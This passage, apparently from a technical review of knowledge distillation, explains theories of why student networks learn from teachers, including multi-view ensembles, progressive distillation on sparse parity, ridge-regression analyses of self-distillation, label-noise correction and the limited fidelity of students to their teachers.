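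An input is multi-view with probability $1-\mu$. Each of the two features of its class then has a total strength of at least 1, and a few features of other classes appear with a strength of at most 0.4. With probability $\mu$ the input is single-view, which means that one of its own class's features is weaker, as are the features of other classes.

The network has two layers, and its score for class $i$ is

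$$F_i(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \phi(\langle w_{i,r}, x_p\rangle)$$

Here $\phi$ is a smoothed ReLU, which is zero for negative values, grows as the fourth power of small positive values and is linear beyond that. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for large enough $k$, gradient descent very probably gives these results:

| Model | Errors on training data | Error rate on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
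| One network trained on labels | None | Between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$ |
| Average of several such networks | None | At most $0.001\mu$ |
| One student of that average | None | At most $0.001\mu$ |

With $\mu = 0.2$, as in the example, the test error is about 10% for the label-trained network and at most 0.02% for the student. A related theorem treats self-distillation as an implicit ensemble of two networks.

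The fourth power helps explain why a network learns only one feature per class. The gradient of $\phi$ grows as the third power, so a unit that is twice as aligned with wheels as with headlights gets an update eight times as large in the direction of wheels. A small early lead therefore grows quickly, and the other feature is still weak when the gradient disappears.

The teacher and student train on the same inputs, so the gain doesn't come from extra data. Many networks fit the training data perfectly, and the soft labels change which of them gradient descent finds, so Xie and colleagues' fixed-dataset theorem doesn't apply here.

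### What the proof relies on

The most important assumption is about the data distribution. Single-view inputs must be rare enough that a network memorises them instead of learning from them. In the main version of the theorem, the training set contains about $k^{0.2}$ of them per class, or 2.5 when there are 100 classes. Multi-view inputs must also contain traces of other classes' features, because the student learns missing features from these traces.

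The result is also asymptotic. In the main version with $k$ classes, the weaker feature of a single-view input has a strength of about $k^{-0.01}$, which is 0.95 for 100 classes and falls to 0.1 only at $10^{100}$ classes. Allen-Zhu and Li allow a wider range of parameters in their appendix, but the theorem is better read as a description of a mechanism than as a prediction for a dataset with 100 classes.

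The smoothed ReLU matters because it suppresses small values before the network adds them. A linear classifier would add up the feature noise from all $k^2$ patches, and with 100 classes the total can reach 10, compared with a signal of about 1. The proof also needs small, independent random starting weights. If every network started from the same weights, gradient descent on the full dataset would keep them identical, and averaging them would add nothing.

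The distillation loss differs slightly from the standard one. It caps the scores and corrects the student only on classes where the student's probability is lower than the teacher's.

Finally, the student must be able to represent everything the teacher has learned. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) models students that learn to resist adversarial attacks (small changes to an input designed to cause errors). In this model, distillation fails with a teacher that uses an extra feature the student can't represent, even though the feature doesn't harm the teacher.

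### Ensembles of networks and ensembles of fixed features

Allen-Zhu and Li compared ordinary networks with models that use fixed random features, as described by the theory of very wide networks. They trained ten models of each kind, averaged their outputs and distilled the average into one student. They also trained the sum of ten models as a single large model. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100.

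| Model | ResNet-28-2 (%) | ResNet-34 (%) | Fixed random features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 76.4 | 71.7 | 31.9 |
| Average of ten | 81.1 | 76.9 | 38.3 |
| Ten trained as one | 73.2 | 68.9 | 41.5 |
| Student of the average | 79.0 | 73.7 | 31.4 |

With fixed features, averaging helps because ten models have more features than one, and training them together helps even more. A single student has only its own features, so it can't keep the improvement. With ordinary networks, training ten together gave no improvement, but a single student kept 56% of the ensemble's gain in one architecture and 40% in the other. This is good evidence that a fixed-feature theory can't explain distillation from ensembles. But these gains are well below the theorem's prediction that the student will match the ensemble almost completely.

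If distilled students have learned most of the available features, averaging them should help less than averaging label-trained networks. With ResNet-28-2, averaging ten label-trained networks added 4.8 points, while averaging ten distilled ones added 1.4.

In another test, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the early layers of a trained network and trained new networks on the output of those layers. When they kept only an eighth of the output channels, single networks' accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.2% in one architecture, but ensembles' accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. Many images evidently contain redundant information that different networks can use, at least after a trained network has processed them.

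Ensembles might instead help because averaging cancels random errors. Microsoft's *Three mysteries in deep learning*, a summary for a wider audience, reports that 100 networks are typically no better than ten, and that ensembles didn't help on artificial data with Gaussian inputs. These are reasonable objections to a simple noise-cancelling account, but they don't rule out that students also benefit from the ensemble's better probabilities, as Menon and colleagues' theory would predict.

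### Do natural images have several views?

Allen-Zhu and Li's direct evidence for multiple views is mainly pictures, such as heatmaps in which ten networks recognise cars by different parts. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) notes that Allen-Zhu and Li give no method for estimating which views a given model uses on a given input.

*On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (Jiang, Baek and Kolter, 2023) tested the idea more systematically. Jiang and colleagues trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10, took the 50 main directions of variation in each network's last hidden layer as its features, and matched features across networks by correlation. Different networks did learn different features, as the theory requires. But images with fewer features were classified correctly more often, the opposite of what the multi-view model predicts. Jiang and colleagues propose instead that typical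 images contain a few common features, while unusual ones contain many rare features.

In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) applied the same method to CIFAR-100 and found the reverse, with more features in the images that networks classified confidently. They also compared 20 label-trained ResNet-18 networks with 20 students of a larger ResNet-152. The students shared more features with the teachers than the label-trained networks did (170 versus 96), but used fewer features per image (about 60 versus 71). Kang and Kim conclude that students improve by aligning with the teacher rather than by learning entirely new features.

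This does not necessarily contradict the multi-view theory, because the count includes every feature that at least one of the 20 networks used. The count would therefore also fall if distilled students became more like one another, which the theory predicts. Their teachers were single networks that used about 59 features per image by the same count, so a student that copied them would not use more. A direct test would need to use an ensemble as the teacher and count each student's features separately.

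*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites experiments by Zhang and Bottou in which an ensemble of small networks did about as well as one larger network on data like the training set, but much better on data unlike it. This suggests that a single training run misses useful features, which supports part of the theory.

Ojha, Li and colleagues showed in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) that students can acquire a property that their own training images don't demonstrate. They trained a teacher on photographs with randomly altered colours, then distilled it using only the original colours. The student gave the same answer to an original and a recoloured photograph 82.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a label-trained network and 92.5% for the teacher. Students of a teacher that had not trained on altered colours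 scored considerably lower, so distillation alone doesn't explain the improvement. The effect was weaker when the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network. In this experiment the teacher had seen altered images that the student had not, whereas in the multi-view theorem both learn from the same data.

### Learning from an unfinished teacher

In the multi-view model, the finished ensemble's soft labels contain traces of features that the student has missed. On some tasks, though, a finished teacher's outputs are nearly identical to the labels, and the useful information appears only earlier in the teacher's training. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies progressive distillation, where the student learns from a series of the teacher's earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training) before it learns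 from the final one.

Their main example is sparse parity, the task mentioned earlier in which only $k$ positions of a long input matter. If the input is a list of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$, the label is the product of the $k$ relevant ones:

$$y = \prod_{i \in S} x_i, \qquad |S| = k$$

Suppose the relevant positions are 2, 5 and 7, with values $-1$, $+1$ and $-1$. The label is their product, $+1$. Changing any one of these three values flips the label, but changing a value elsewhere has no effect. The relevant positions are hard to find because the label is uncorrelated with any single value or pair of values. With 100 positions, six of them relevant, there are about 1.2 billion possible sets of relevant positions.

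Panigrahi and colleagues trained a teacher with 50,000 hidden units on this version. Its accuracy stayed flat for almost ten million steps and then rose sharply. During the rise, the teacher's outputs correlated much more strongly with each of the six relevant values than with the others, but these correlations faded as training continued.

A student with only 100 hidden units reached 100% accuracy when it trained for a million steps on a checkpoint from the middle of the rise and then on the final teacher. Checkpoints from the beginning or end of the rise didn't work. The student could learn from the middle checkpoint which positions mattered. Panigrahi and colleagues call this sequence of easier tasks an implicit curriculum.

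Earlier explanations of distillation don't account for this. The experiments used a temperature close to zero, which made the teacher's outputs nearly one-hot, so softer labels can't be the reason. In sparse parity the true class probabilities are also always 0 or 1, so a teacher that estimated them perfectly would add nothing to the labels.

### Why the lower bound matters

Panigrahi and colleagues prove that with one intermediate checkpoint, a student with one hidden layer can reach a loss of $\epsilon$ using roughly

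$$\frac{2^k k^4 d^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

examples, leaving out logarithms and smaller terms. If the final teacher has a loss of order $d^{-c}$, with $c \ge 1$, then one-shot distillation from that teacher alone needs at least on the order of

$$d^{\min(2c,\,k-1)}$$

The first formula alone would not prove that checkpoints help, because one-shot distillation might need just as few examples. As with hard labels, proving a gap requires a lower bound for the alternative. Xie and colleagues draw the same contrast between their matrix result, which has upper and lower bounds, and the results of Safaryan and colleagues, which have only upper bounds. The multi-view theorem includes the required lower bound: label training leaves an error of at least $0.49\mu$.

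With six relevant positions and a very accurate teacher, doubling the input length multiplies the number of examples needed for progressive distillation by about 4, and the minimum number for one-shot distillation by 32. The exponent $2c$ arises because a nearly perfect teacher still correlates slightly with the relevant values. The correlation is at most about $d^{-c}$, and detecting one that small takes about $d^{2c}$ examples. If $c = 1$, the lower bound is only $d^2$ and the theorem shows no gap, so the result depends on the final teacher being accurate enough that its outputs reveal little of what it learned earlier in training.

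The lower bounds also apply only to particular learning methods. The exponent $k-1$ comes from the statistical query model, which describes algorithms that learn from noisy averages over many examples, as gradient descent does. Solving the task as a system of linear equations modulo 2 could identify the relevant positions from little more than $d$ labelled examples. Similarly, the multi-view lower bound is for plain gradient descent, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that randomly cropping the images might also make a network learn several views. So the labels contain enough information to learn these features in principle, but the usual training methods don't extract it efficiently.

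The proof for sparse parity also simplifies training. The first layer takes one large gradient step, and after that only the output layer changes. Each step uses many examples, whereas the experiments used one example per step.

### From parity to language

For language, Panigrahi and colleagues used BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words. They began with sentences from an artificial grammar, where the teacher's loss barely moved at first, then dropped quickly and levelled off. They hid the words near a gap and measured how much the teacher's prediction changed. The teacher relied on these nearby words most in the middle of the drop, and later made more use of distant words.

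The checkpoint from that moment was also the best single intermediate teacher. Students that learned from a series of checkpoints used long contexts better than students of the final teacher, and their internal representations reflected the grammar more accurately. Training BERT on Wikipedia and books produced the same three phases, and progressive distillation again made the student more accurate.

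Short word patterns may play the same role in language as individual input values do in parity. The most useful checkpoint is the one that depends most on short patterns, which makes this plausible, but for language there is no theorem and no lower bound for one-shot distillation.

### A curriculum from the teacher's layers

Developers often have only the final version of a teacher. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction*, Gupta and Karmalkar obtain a similar benefit from the layers of that final network. They randomly mix a teacher layer's outputs to fit the student's smaller width, train the matching student layer to reproduce the mixed outputs, and then move on to deeper layers. Finally, they train the whole student on the teacher's final outputs.

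For sparse parity, this works because the teacher's first-layer weights stay much larger at the relevant positions, even after its outputs no longer reveal them. In the proof, the typical correlation between a randomly mixed output and an input value is at least $d$ times as large for relevant positions as for irrelevant ones. Once the student has found the $k$ relevant positions, it must choose among about $2^k$ possible functions rather than about $d^k$.

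Gupta and Karmalkar prove that the number of examples needed is polynomial in $d$, multiplied by $2^{O(k)}/\epsilon^2$. The lower bound for one-shot distillation comes directly from Panigrahi and colleagues. Their theorem requires $d$ to be at least of order $k^4$. For $k = 6$ that is 1,296 before constants, so the experiments with 100 positions are probably outside its range. The method still worked in those experiments. After a million steps the student did about as well as with progressive distillation, while one-shot distillation had made no significant progress after two million.

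They also tested BERT models on the artificial grammar, giving every student 6,000 training steps. Students that learned from three teacher layers in turn did better than those trained by one-shot distillation, but students that learned from a single layer did worse. The order of the layers therefore seems to matter, not just the extra information in them. On Wikipedia text, a student that learned from four intermediate layers was clearly more accurate than a one-shot student after 24,000 steps. The method needs the teacher's weights, so it can't be used with a model available only through its outputs.

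## How can a student outperform its teacher?

*Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) reported the best-known cases of students outperforming their teachers. The researchers applied self-distillation to image networks, training each student on the same images as its teacher but from new random initial weights. On CIFAR-100, four teachers, all versions of DenseNet, had error rates between 16.9% and 18.3%. Their students' error rates were 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points lower.

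On CIFAR-10, five of eight students improved on their teachers, by at most 0.3 points, and three did slightly worse. The size of the gain also depended partly on the random start. The student with the largest CIFAR-100 gain had an error rate of 16.95%, but a second student of the same teacher, trained from a different random start, had 17.61%, which halves the gain. When each student became the teacher of the next, the improvement levelled off within a few generations.

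A student outperforming its teacher is puzzling because the student gets no new data. The teacher's outputs depend only on the training set, which the student also has, and on the teacher's random start. An exact copy would repeat the teacher's mistakes, so a theory has to explain why the student doesn't copy the teacher exactly and why the difference is an improvement. In the multi-view theory, the student learns features from the teacher in addition to those it would have found from its own random start. The other main explanation is regularization, which is the subject of most theorems about self-distillation.

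### Shrinking the same fit twice

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett gave the first theoretical analysis of self-distillation in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (2020). They studied kernel regression, which fits a curve to data while penalising complicated curves. Self-distillation also amplifies regularisation in ridge regression, which penalises large weights in a linear model, and the arithmetic is simpler.

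Ridge regression treats the training labels as a sum of independent components, one for each direction in which the inputs vary. If a direction has strength $s$ (roughly, how much the inputs vary along it) and the penalty is $c$, the fitted model keeps a fraction

$$k = \frac{s}{s+c}$$

of that component. With a penalty of 1, a direction of strength 9 keeps 0.9 of its size and a direction of strength 1 keeps 0.5. A student that fits the teacher's predictions with the same penalty shrinks them again, to 0.81 and 0.25. The penalty is what prevents an exact copy, and it affects the weak direction most.

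Whether this helps depends on how much of each component is signal. Suppose the squared signal is 4 in the strong direction and 1/3 in the weak one, and label noise adds variance 1 to each. A fit that keeps a fraction $k$ of a component has expected squared error $(1-k)^2$ times the squared signal plus $k^2$ times the noise variance.

| Fit | Strong direction keeps | Weak direction keeps | Total expected error |
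|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| First student | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| Second student | 0.73 | 0.13 | 1.10 |
| Third student | 0.66 | 0.06 | 1.20 |

The first student loses more noise than signal. By the third student, the loss of signal outweighs the benefit of losing noise, and the student is worse than the original teacher.

Repeated distillation has a slightly different effect from increasing the penalty. In a single ridge fit, the strong direction keeps at most nine times as large a fraction as the weak one, however large the penalty. With distillation, the ratio is 1.8 for the teacher and grows by a factor of 1.8 each round, so it exceeds nine with the third student.

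Mobahi and colleagues' version differs only in that it fixes the training error allowed in each fit and lets the penalty adjust. They prove that the weak directions still shrink faster than the strong ones. The targets also shrink each round, and once their mean square falls below the allowed error, a function that is zero everywhere meets the limit, so the model collapses to zero and stays there.

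They also prove a lower bound on the number of rounds before this happens. Let $\rho$ be the root-mean-square size of the original labels divided by the permitted root-mean-square error, and let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest. At least $(\rho-1)/\kappa$ rounds are possible. For $\rho = 10$ and $\kappa = 9$, this guarantees only one round, and the guarantee is weaker still for data with very unequal directions. In an example with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the fit improved at first, then became too flat, and collapsed after three rounds.

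These theorems describe how self-distillation regularizes, but they do not prove that the student will be better than its teacher. If the teacher in the table had a penalty of 9, it would keep only 0.5 of the first component and 0.1 of the second, which is already too little. Its error would be 1.53, and its student's would be 2.64.

### How much weight should the teacher get?

A student can learn from both the teacher's predictions, with weight $\lambda$, and the original labels, with weight $1-\lambda$. Developers normally keep $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, but in ridge regression the best value can lie outside this range.

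*Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) covers ridge regression on fixed inputs, with labels that follow a linear rule plus noise. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) credits it with showing that the best $\lambda$ can exceed 1 when the labels are very noisy. The student then learns from the teacher's predictions minus a multiple of the labels. This helps because the teacher's predictions still contain some of the labels' noise, and subtracting the labels removes more of it. In the example above, with a penalty of 1, the best $\lambda$ is 1.04 when the noise variance is 1 and 2.2 when it is 4.

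Dang and colleagues proved a more general result, with no assumptions about how the inputs or labels arise. Let $R(c)$ be the teacher's expected squared error on new data at penalty $c$, and let $D(c)$ be the average squared difference between the predictions of the teacher and of a student trained only on them. If $D(c)$ is not zero, the best weight and the resulting error are

$$\lambda^* = -\frac{c\,R'(c)}{2D(c)}, \qquad R_{\text{student}} = R(c) - \frac{c^2 R'(c)^2}{4D(c)}$$

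So the student is strictly better than the teacher unless $R'(c) = 0$, meaning that a small change in the penalty would not affect the teacher's error.

The main step is a short calculation. Where the teacher keeps a fraction $k$ of a component, the pure student keeps $k^2$, and

$$k - k^2 = \frac{sc}{(s+c)^2} = -c\,\frac{dk}{dc}$$

The difference between teacher and student is therefore proportional to the change a slightly different penalty would make to the teacher. Giving the teacher's predictions a positive weight has nearly the same effect as raising the penalty, and a negative weight is like lowering it. The mixed student's error is $R + \lambda c R' + \lambda^2 D$, and minimising this quadratic over $\lambda$ gives the two formulas.

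The example illustrates all three cases:

| Penalty | Teacher's error | Error with teacher's predictions only | Best weight on teacher | Error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (too low) | 1.18 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 2.44 (best) | 1.05 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 9 (too high) | 1.53 | 2.64 | −1.22 | 1.05 |

With the right weight, distillation almost entirely corrects a penalty that is too large or too small. When the penalty is already the best one, the best weight is zero and the student is identical to the teacher.

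The best student is never worse than the teacher, since a weight of zero gives back the teacher. The theorem adds that the best student is strictly better, but this holds only for the best weight, which depends on the error on new data. Dang and colleagues therefore also give a way to estimate that weight from the training data. Their method fits the teacher and a student trained only on the teacher's predictions, scales up each model's training errors to correct for overfitting, and puts the results into the formula for the best weight. It needs no search over weights and no held-out data. They prove that the estimate converges to the best weight as the numbers of examples and features grow together. On a small dataset, an estimated weight could still make the student slightly worse than the teacher.

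The gain depends closely on reusing the same data. Dang and colleagues also prove that, when all directions are equally strong and the numbers of examples are equal, combining the teacher with a model fitted to fresh inputs labelled by the teacher is never better, at the best weights, than reusing the original inputs. The identity above relies on shrinking the same components twice, which does not happen with new inputs.

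### Can it beat a well-tuned teacher?

Self-distillation is useful in its own right only if it beats the best single ridge fit. If it only corrected a bad penalty, a developer could choose a better penalty instead.

In the example, the student outperforms its teacher very slightly. The ideal fractions to keep are 0.8 and 0.25, which give an error of 1.050. The best single penalty gives an error of 1.053. A student with a penalty of 1.15 and a weight of 0.86 on its teacher matches the ideal.

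One penalty is not enough because it sets both fractions at once. The ideal $k$ satisfies $k/(1-k) = \text{squared signal}/\text{noise variance}$, while ridge regression gives $k/(1-k) = s/c$. These values of $k$ agree in every direction only if the squared signal is proportional to the strength. In the example, the strong direction is 9 times as strong as the weak one but has 12 times the squared signal. If it had 9 times the squared signal instead, the right penalty would be ideal for both directions and self-distillation could add nothing.

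Das and Sanghavi found conditions under which the best student beats the best ridge fit, and Dang and colleagues extended them to any squared prediction error. Their test compares $D$ with the curvature $R''(c^*)$ of the teacher's error at the best penalty $c^*$. If $D(c^*) < \tfrac{1}{2}c^{*2}R''(c^*)$, some student with a different penalty does better than every ridge fit. The test correctly predicted the outcome on all four real datasets they tried. Self-distillation beat the best ridge fit on BlogFeedback and Air Quality, two standard regression datasets, but not on Communities and Crime or on CIFAR-10 with features from a pretrained ResNet.

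*Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) extends Das and Sanghavi's setting to several rounds, which gives more freedom because the penalty and the weight can be tuned in each. Dang and colleagues note that the gains from this method depend on how the signal aligns with the directions of the data, which fits the calculation above. They also prove that the error never rises from round to round if each student learns from the best-weighted mixture of its teacher's predictions and the targets its teacher was trained on. This is consistent with the eventual decline in Mobahi and colleagues' analysis, where every student learns only from its teacher. If the mixture instead always includes the original labels, even the best weight can leave a later student worse than an earlier one.

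Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026) proved the strongest result on repeated rounds in *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators*. They consider every method that multiplies each component by a function of its strength, including ridge regression and gradient descent that stops early. Principal components regression, which keeps the strongest directions and drops the rest, is a limiting case. In their main model, the labels follow a linear rule plus noise. The inputs vary equally in all directions except $m$ directions, called spikes, where they vary more, by a different amount in each.

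As the numbers of examples and features grow together, $m$ rounds of self-distillation reach the lowest error that any method in the class can achieve, and fewer rounds cannot. When there are no spikes, self-distillation does not improve on a well-tuned ridge fit, because ridge regression is already optimal.

The proof also helps explain the result. The ideal function is a ratio of two polynomials, which can be written as a weighted sum of $m+1$ ridge fits with different penalties. Each round of distillation contributes one more ridge fit. Self-distillation is thus one way to build a more flexible shrinkage rule, and a developer who knew the penalties and weights could compute the weighted sum directly.

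The optimal settings are also far from normal practice, because all but one of the $m+1$ penalties are negative and can enlarge a component instead of shrinking it. Lecoiu and colleagues prove that self-distillation with ordinary positive penalties still approaches the optimum as the number of rounds increases, and their proof does not assume spikes. They also give a procedure for choosing the settings from data.

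For particular choices of signal and noise, they calculated how much the best self-distilled model reduces prediction error compared with the best ridge fit. The largest reductions were 45% and 30% in two cases with more features than examples, and 4% and 12% in two cases with fewer. They confirmed the pattern in simulations but did not test it on real data.

### Correcting wrong labels

The noise in ridge regression is a small error in every label. In classification, some labels are wrong, and a teacher may correct them. If 40% of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong, and a teacher trained on them classifies 85% of the same examples correctly, its predictions are much better targets than the labels because only 15% of them are wrong.

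Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, analysed self-distillation for linear classifiers on two overlapping clouds of points, with a fixed share of the labels flipped at random. They used the replica method from statistical physics, which gives precise formulas but does not rigorously prove them. They checked the formulas against simulations and tuned every setting, including the teacher's penalty.

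With no flipped labels, one round of self-distillation lowered the error rate by less than 0.4 percentage points. With many flipped labels, the gains were much larger, and students trained on only the teacher's most probable label did almost as well as those trained on its probabilities. So in this model, self-distillation works mainly by correcting labels, and the extra information in the teacher's probabilities, called dark knowledge, adds little.

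The gain was largest for datasets of moderate size. The teacher is too inaccurate to correct the labels when there are too few examples, and it is already close to the best possible classifier when there are very many. Too many rounds did harm here too. The error rate approaches 50%, no better than guessing, when regularization is very strong and there are too few examples for the amount of noise in the inputs.

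Takanami and colleagues tested these predictions on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped, training only the last layer of a pretrained ResNet. Self-distillation improved performance by about 5% with a moderate number of examples and made almost no difference with many. They could not test the predicted decline for very small datasets because the test would have required too few images.

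### Inherited regularization and weak teachers

A student can also benefit from a penalty applied only to its teacher. In the example, a student without a penalty copies the teacher's predictions, so it keeps 0.9 and 0.5 of the two components and has an error of 1.18. The same student trained on the labels would keep all the noise and have an error of 2.

Saglietti and Zdeborová (2021), in *Solvable Model for Inheriting the Regularization through Knowledge Distillation*, studied this effect when the student can't copy the teacher exactly because it can use only some of the teacher's inputs. Their data also come from two clouds of points. Using the replica method and simulations, they found that the student inherits the benefit of the teacher's regularization without any tuning of its own, even if nobody knows how the teacher was regularized. But if a developer can apply the same kind of regularization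 directly to the student and tune it, distillation doesn't improve the student further.

The student can do better than this only if the teacher has something that ordinary training cannot provide. When the two clouds have different sizes, even the best-tuned logistic regression falls short of the optimum, although a simple weighted average of the training points reaches it. A teacher built from that average can pass its advantage on to the student.

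A teacher weaker than its student may also help the student do better than it would by training on labels. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz and colleagues, 2025) examines when a weaker teacher's labels are better than true ones, mainly for linear models with no penalty. In the example, if a weak teacher can use only the strong direction and neither model has a penalty, the teacher keeps all of the strong component and none of the weak one, which gives an error of 1.33. A student that copies this teacher has the same error, while one trained on labels has an error of 2. Ignoring a direction helps whenever its squared signal is smaller than its noise.

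Furlanello and colleagues observed something similar in deep networks. They trained a DenseNet to match Wide-ResNets, another type of image network. The Wide-ResNets were all weaker than the DenseNet, which had an error rate of 17.7% when trained on labels.

| Wide-ResNet teacher's error (%) | DenseNet student's error (%) |
|---|---|
| 30.1 | 24.9 |
| 25.3 | 18.5 |
| 20.9 | 17.5 |
| 19.1 | 16.8 |

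Every student outperformed its teacher, but only the two best teachers were more useful for training than the labels. The later discussion of better teachers that produce worse students covers such cases in language models.

### Do deep networks improve for the same reasons?

Mobahi and colleagues tested their theory on deep networks by running more than ten rounds of self-distillation with ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Test accuracy rose over the first rounds and then fell, as in the ridge example, while accuracy on the original training labels fell in every round. The pattern, averaged over ten runs, was similar with squared error and cross-entropy.

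The falling training accuracy is weak evidence for the regularization account, because any series of imperfect copies would drift away from the labels. A better test compared each student with a network trained on the labels only until it reached the same training loss. The two performed differently on test images, so self-distillation does more than fit the labels less closely. This agrees with the theory, but it doesn't show that the networks are shrinking weak directions.

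Furlanello and colleagues found that language-model students modelled news text better than their teachers, but only when they also learned from the original text. Their image students did better without labels. They suggest that this is because the image teachers had fitted their training labels completely, while the language teachers were far from doing so. This agrees well with the ridge regression results, in which a student needs to put more weight on the labels when its teacher fits the data too loosely.

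Other evidence suggests that regularization is only part of the explanation. Correcting wrong labels is unlikely to explain the gains of about one point on CIFAR-100, which has far fewer wrong labels than the datasets where Takanami and colleagues found large effects. Most of the ridge results also predict that the gain will shrink or disappear once the teacher's penalty is well chosen. The born-again students kept their teachers' training settings, so those experiments don't show whether a better-regularized teacher would have matched them.

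Furlanello and colleagues' shuffling experiment is also hard to explain with regularization alone. When they randomly rearranged the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes, the four DenseNet students kept only about 40% of their average gain. Shuffled probabilities limit a student's confidence as much as the originals do, so most of the gain seems to depend on which wrong classes the teacher gave higher probabilities.

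Networks differ most clearly from ridge regression when the predictions of several generations are averaged. For the smallest DenseNet, the first and second students had error rates of 17.6% and 17.2%, but averaging the predictions of two consecutive generations reduced the error rate to 15.8%. Successive networks must therefore make different mistakes, as the multi-view theory predicts. Successive ridge fits differ only in how much they shrink each component, so averaging them just gives another shrinkage rule.

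## Does a student really copy its teacher?

A student that outperforms its teacher cannot be an exact copy. In the usual account of distillation, which goes back to Hinton and colleagues, a student does well by matching its teacher. Two groups of experiments complicate this account. In the first, students match their teachers much less closely than the training objective implies. In the second, students pick up traits of the teacher that their training data do not seem to contain.

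### How closely do students match?

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) separated fidelity from accuracy. They measured fidelity mainly by agreement, the share of test inputs for which teacher and student predict the same class. They trained the students on soft labels alone, so that hard labels could not make the students' predictions differ from the teacher's.

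Copying worked on an easy task. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small image network, trained on only 200 handwritten digits to an accuracy of about 85%. A student with the same architecture, trained on the teacher's soft labels for up to about 760,000 images, agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images and was no more accurate.

On CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-56 as both teacher and student, agreement between the two stayed below 80% even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the transfer set. The extra images raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. With few images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, and it lost that advantage as it became a closer copy. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which was much more accurate than a single network, agreement and accuracy rose together.

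Even these agreement figures overstate how much the student copies, because two accurate models often agree by both being right. A model with 95% accuracy and one with 75% must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither has learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore distilled a second set of students from an independently trained teacher. Those students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

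### Why the copies are imperfect

Students' lack of capacity can't be the main reason for low fidelity, because it also occurs when student and teacher have the same architecture. When the teacher was an ensemble, larger students hardly matched it any better. Stanton and colleagues also found low fidelity with another family of image networks, on ImageNet, and in a test on film reviews.

They then asked whether the students had seen too few of the teacher's outputs. With a teacher ensemble of five networks and a temperature of 4, the best of many ways of varying the training images gave 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for ordinary cropping and flipping. They also trained a teacher on half of CIFAR-100. A student that learned from the other half agreed with the teacher more often than one that learned from the teacher's own half, but it was less accurate. The best agreement in this test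 was about 85%.

The remaining possible explanation was optimisation, for which the evidence is more direct. In a simplified experiment with a smaller ResNet-20, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. A perfect solution existed, since the teacher's own weights would have given 100%. Stanton and colleagues started some students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still ended at a poor solution when the teacher's share was 25% or less, but agreement jumped to nearly 100% when it was 37.5%.

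Stanton and colleagues call optimisation a key reason for low fidelity, but their results suggest that it combines with a shortage of data. With ordinary cropping and flipping, ResNet-56 students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the training images but still disagreed with them on many test images. More varied inputs would show more of the teacher's behaviour, but they also make optimisation harder. In self-distillation, combining rotations, vertical flips and colour changes reduced agreement to 60% even on the transfer set. Phuong and Lampert's linear student avoids this optimisation problem because its loss has a single minimum.

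### Students that exaggerate

A student's mismatches with its teacher can follow a pattern that an average agreement figure doesn't show. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compared the probabilities that teacher and student gave to the teacher's top class on each example. In most of the more than 20 settings tested, the student exaggerated the teacher's confidence. On image tasks, the student was usually even less confident than the teacher on examples where the teacher was unsure. In most of the language tasks, the student was even more confident on examples where the teacher was already confident. The pattern also appeared in self-distillation and often on the training data, although it was weak for the CIFAR-10 training images and absent in some language tests with different architectures.

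Their explanation extends Mobahi and colleagues' result from explicit penalties to gradient descent. In linear regression, gradient flow from zero fits the strong directions of the data first. After time $t$, it has fitted a fraction $1-e^{-st}$ of the component in a direction of strength $s$. If the teacher stops at time $T$ and the student then trains on its predictions for time $t$, the student ends up with

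$$\big(1-e^{-st}\big)\big(1-e^{-sT}\big)$$

If two directions have strengths 3 and 1, and teacher and student each train for one unit of time, the teacher fits 0.95 of the strong component and 0.63 of the weak one, while the student fits 0.90 and 0.40. Slower learning explains only some of this difference, because when the teacher had fitted 0.90 of the strong component, it had already fitted 0.54 of the weak one, compared with the student's 0.40. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that whenever teacher and student have fitted a stronger direction equally well, the student has fitted less of any weaker one.

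The effect depends on stopping early. As $t$ grows, the first factor approaches 1 and the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher, whereas Stanton and colleagues' ResNet-20 students were still far from exact copies after 5,000 passes. The linear theorem therefore can't fully explain why deep networks deviate from their teachers. But Nagarajan and colleagues did observe the same preference for strong directions in the first-layer weights of a small network trained on a dataset based on MNIST.

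To connect the two kinds of exaggeration, they gave some CIFAR-100 images wrong labels. Gradient descent is slow to fit such labels, so the teacher had low confidence on them, and the student had even lower confidence. The student was also about 3 percentage points more accurate than its teacher, which had the same architecture, presumably because the student had fit less of the label noise.

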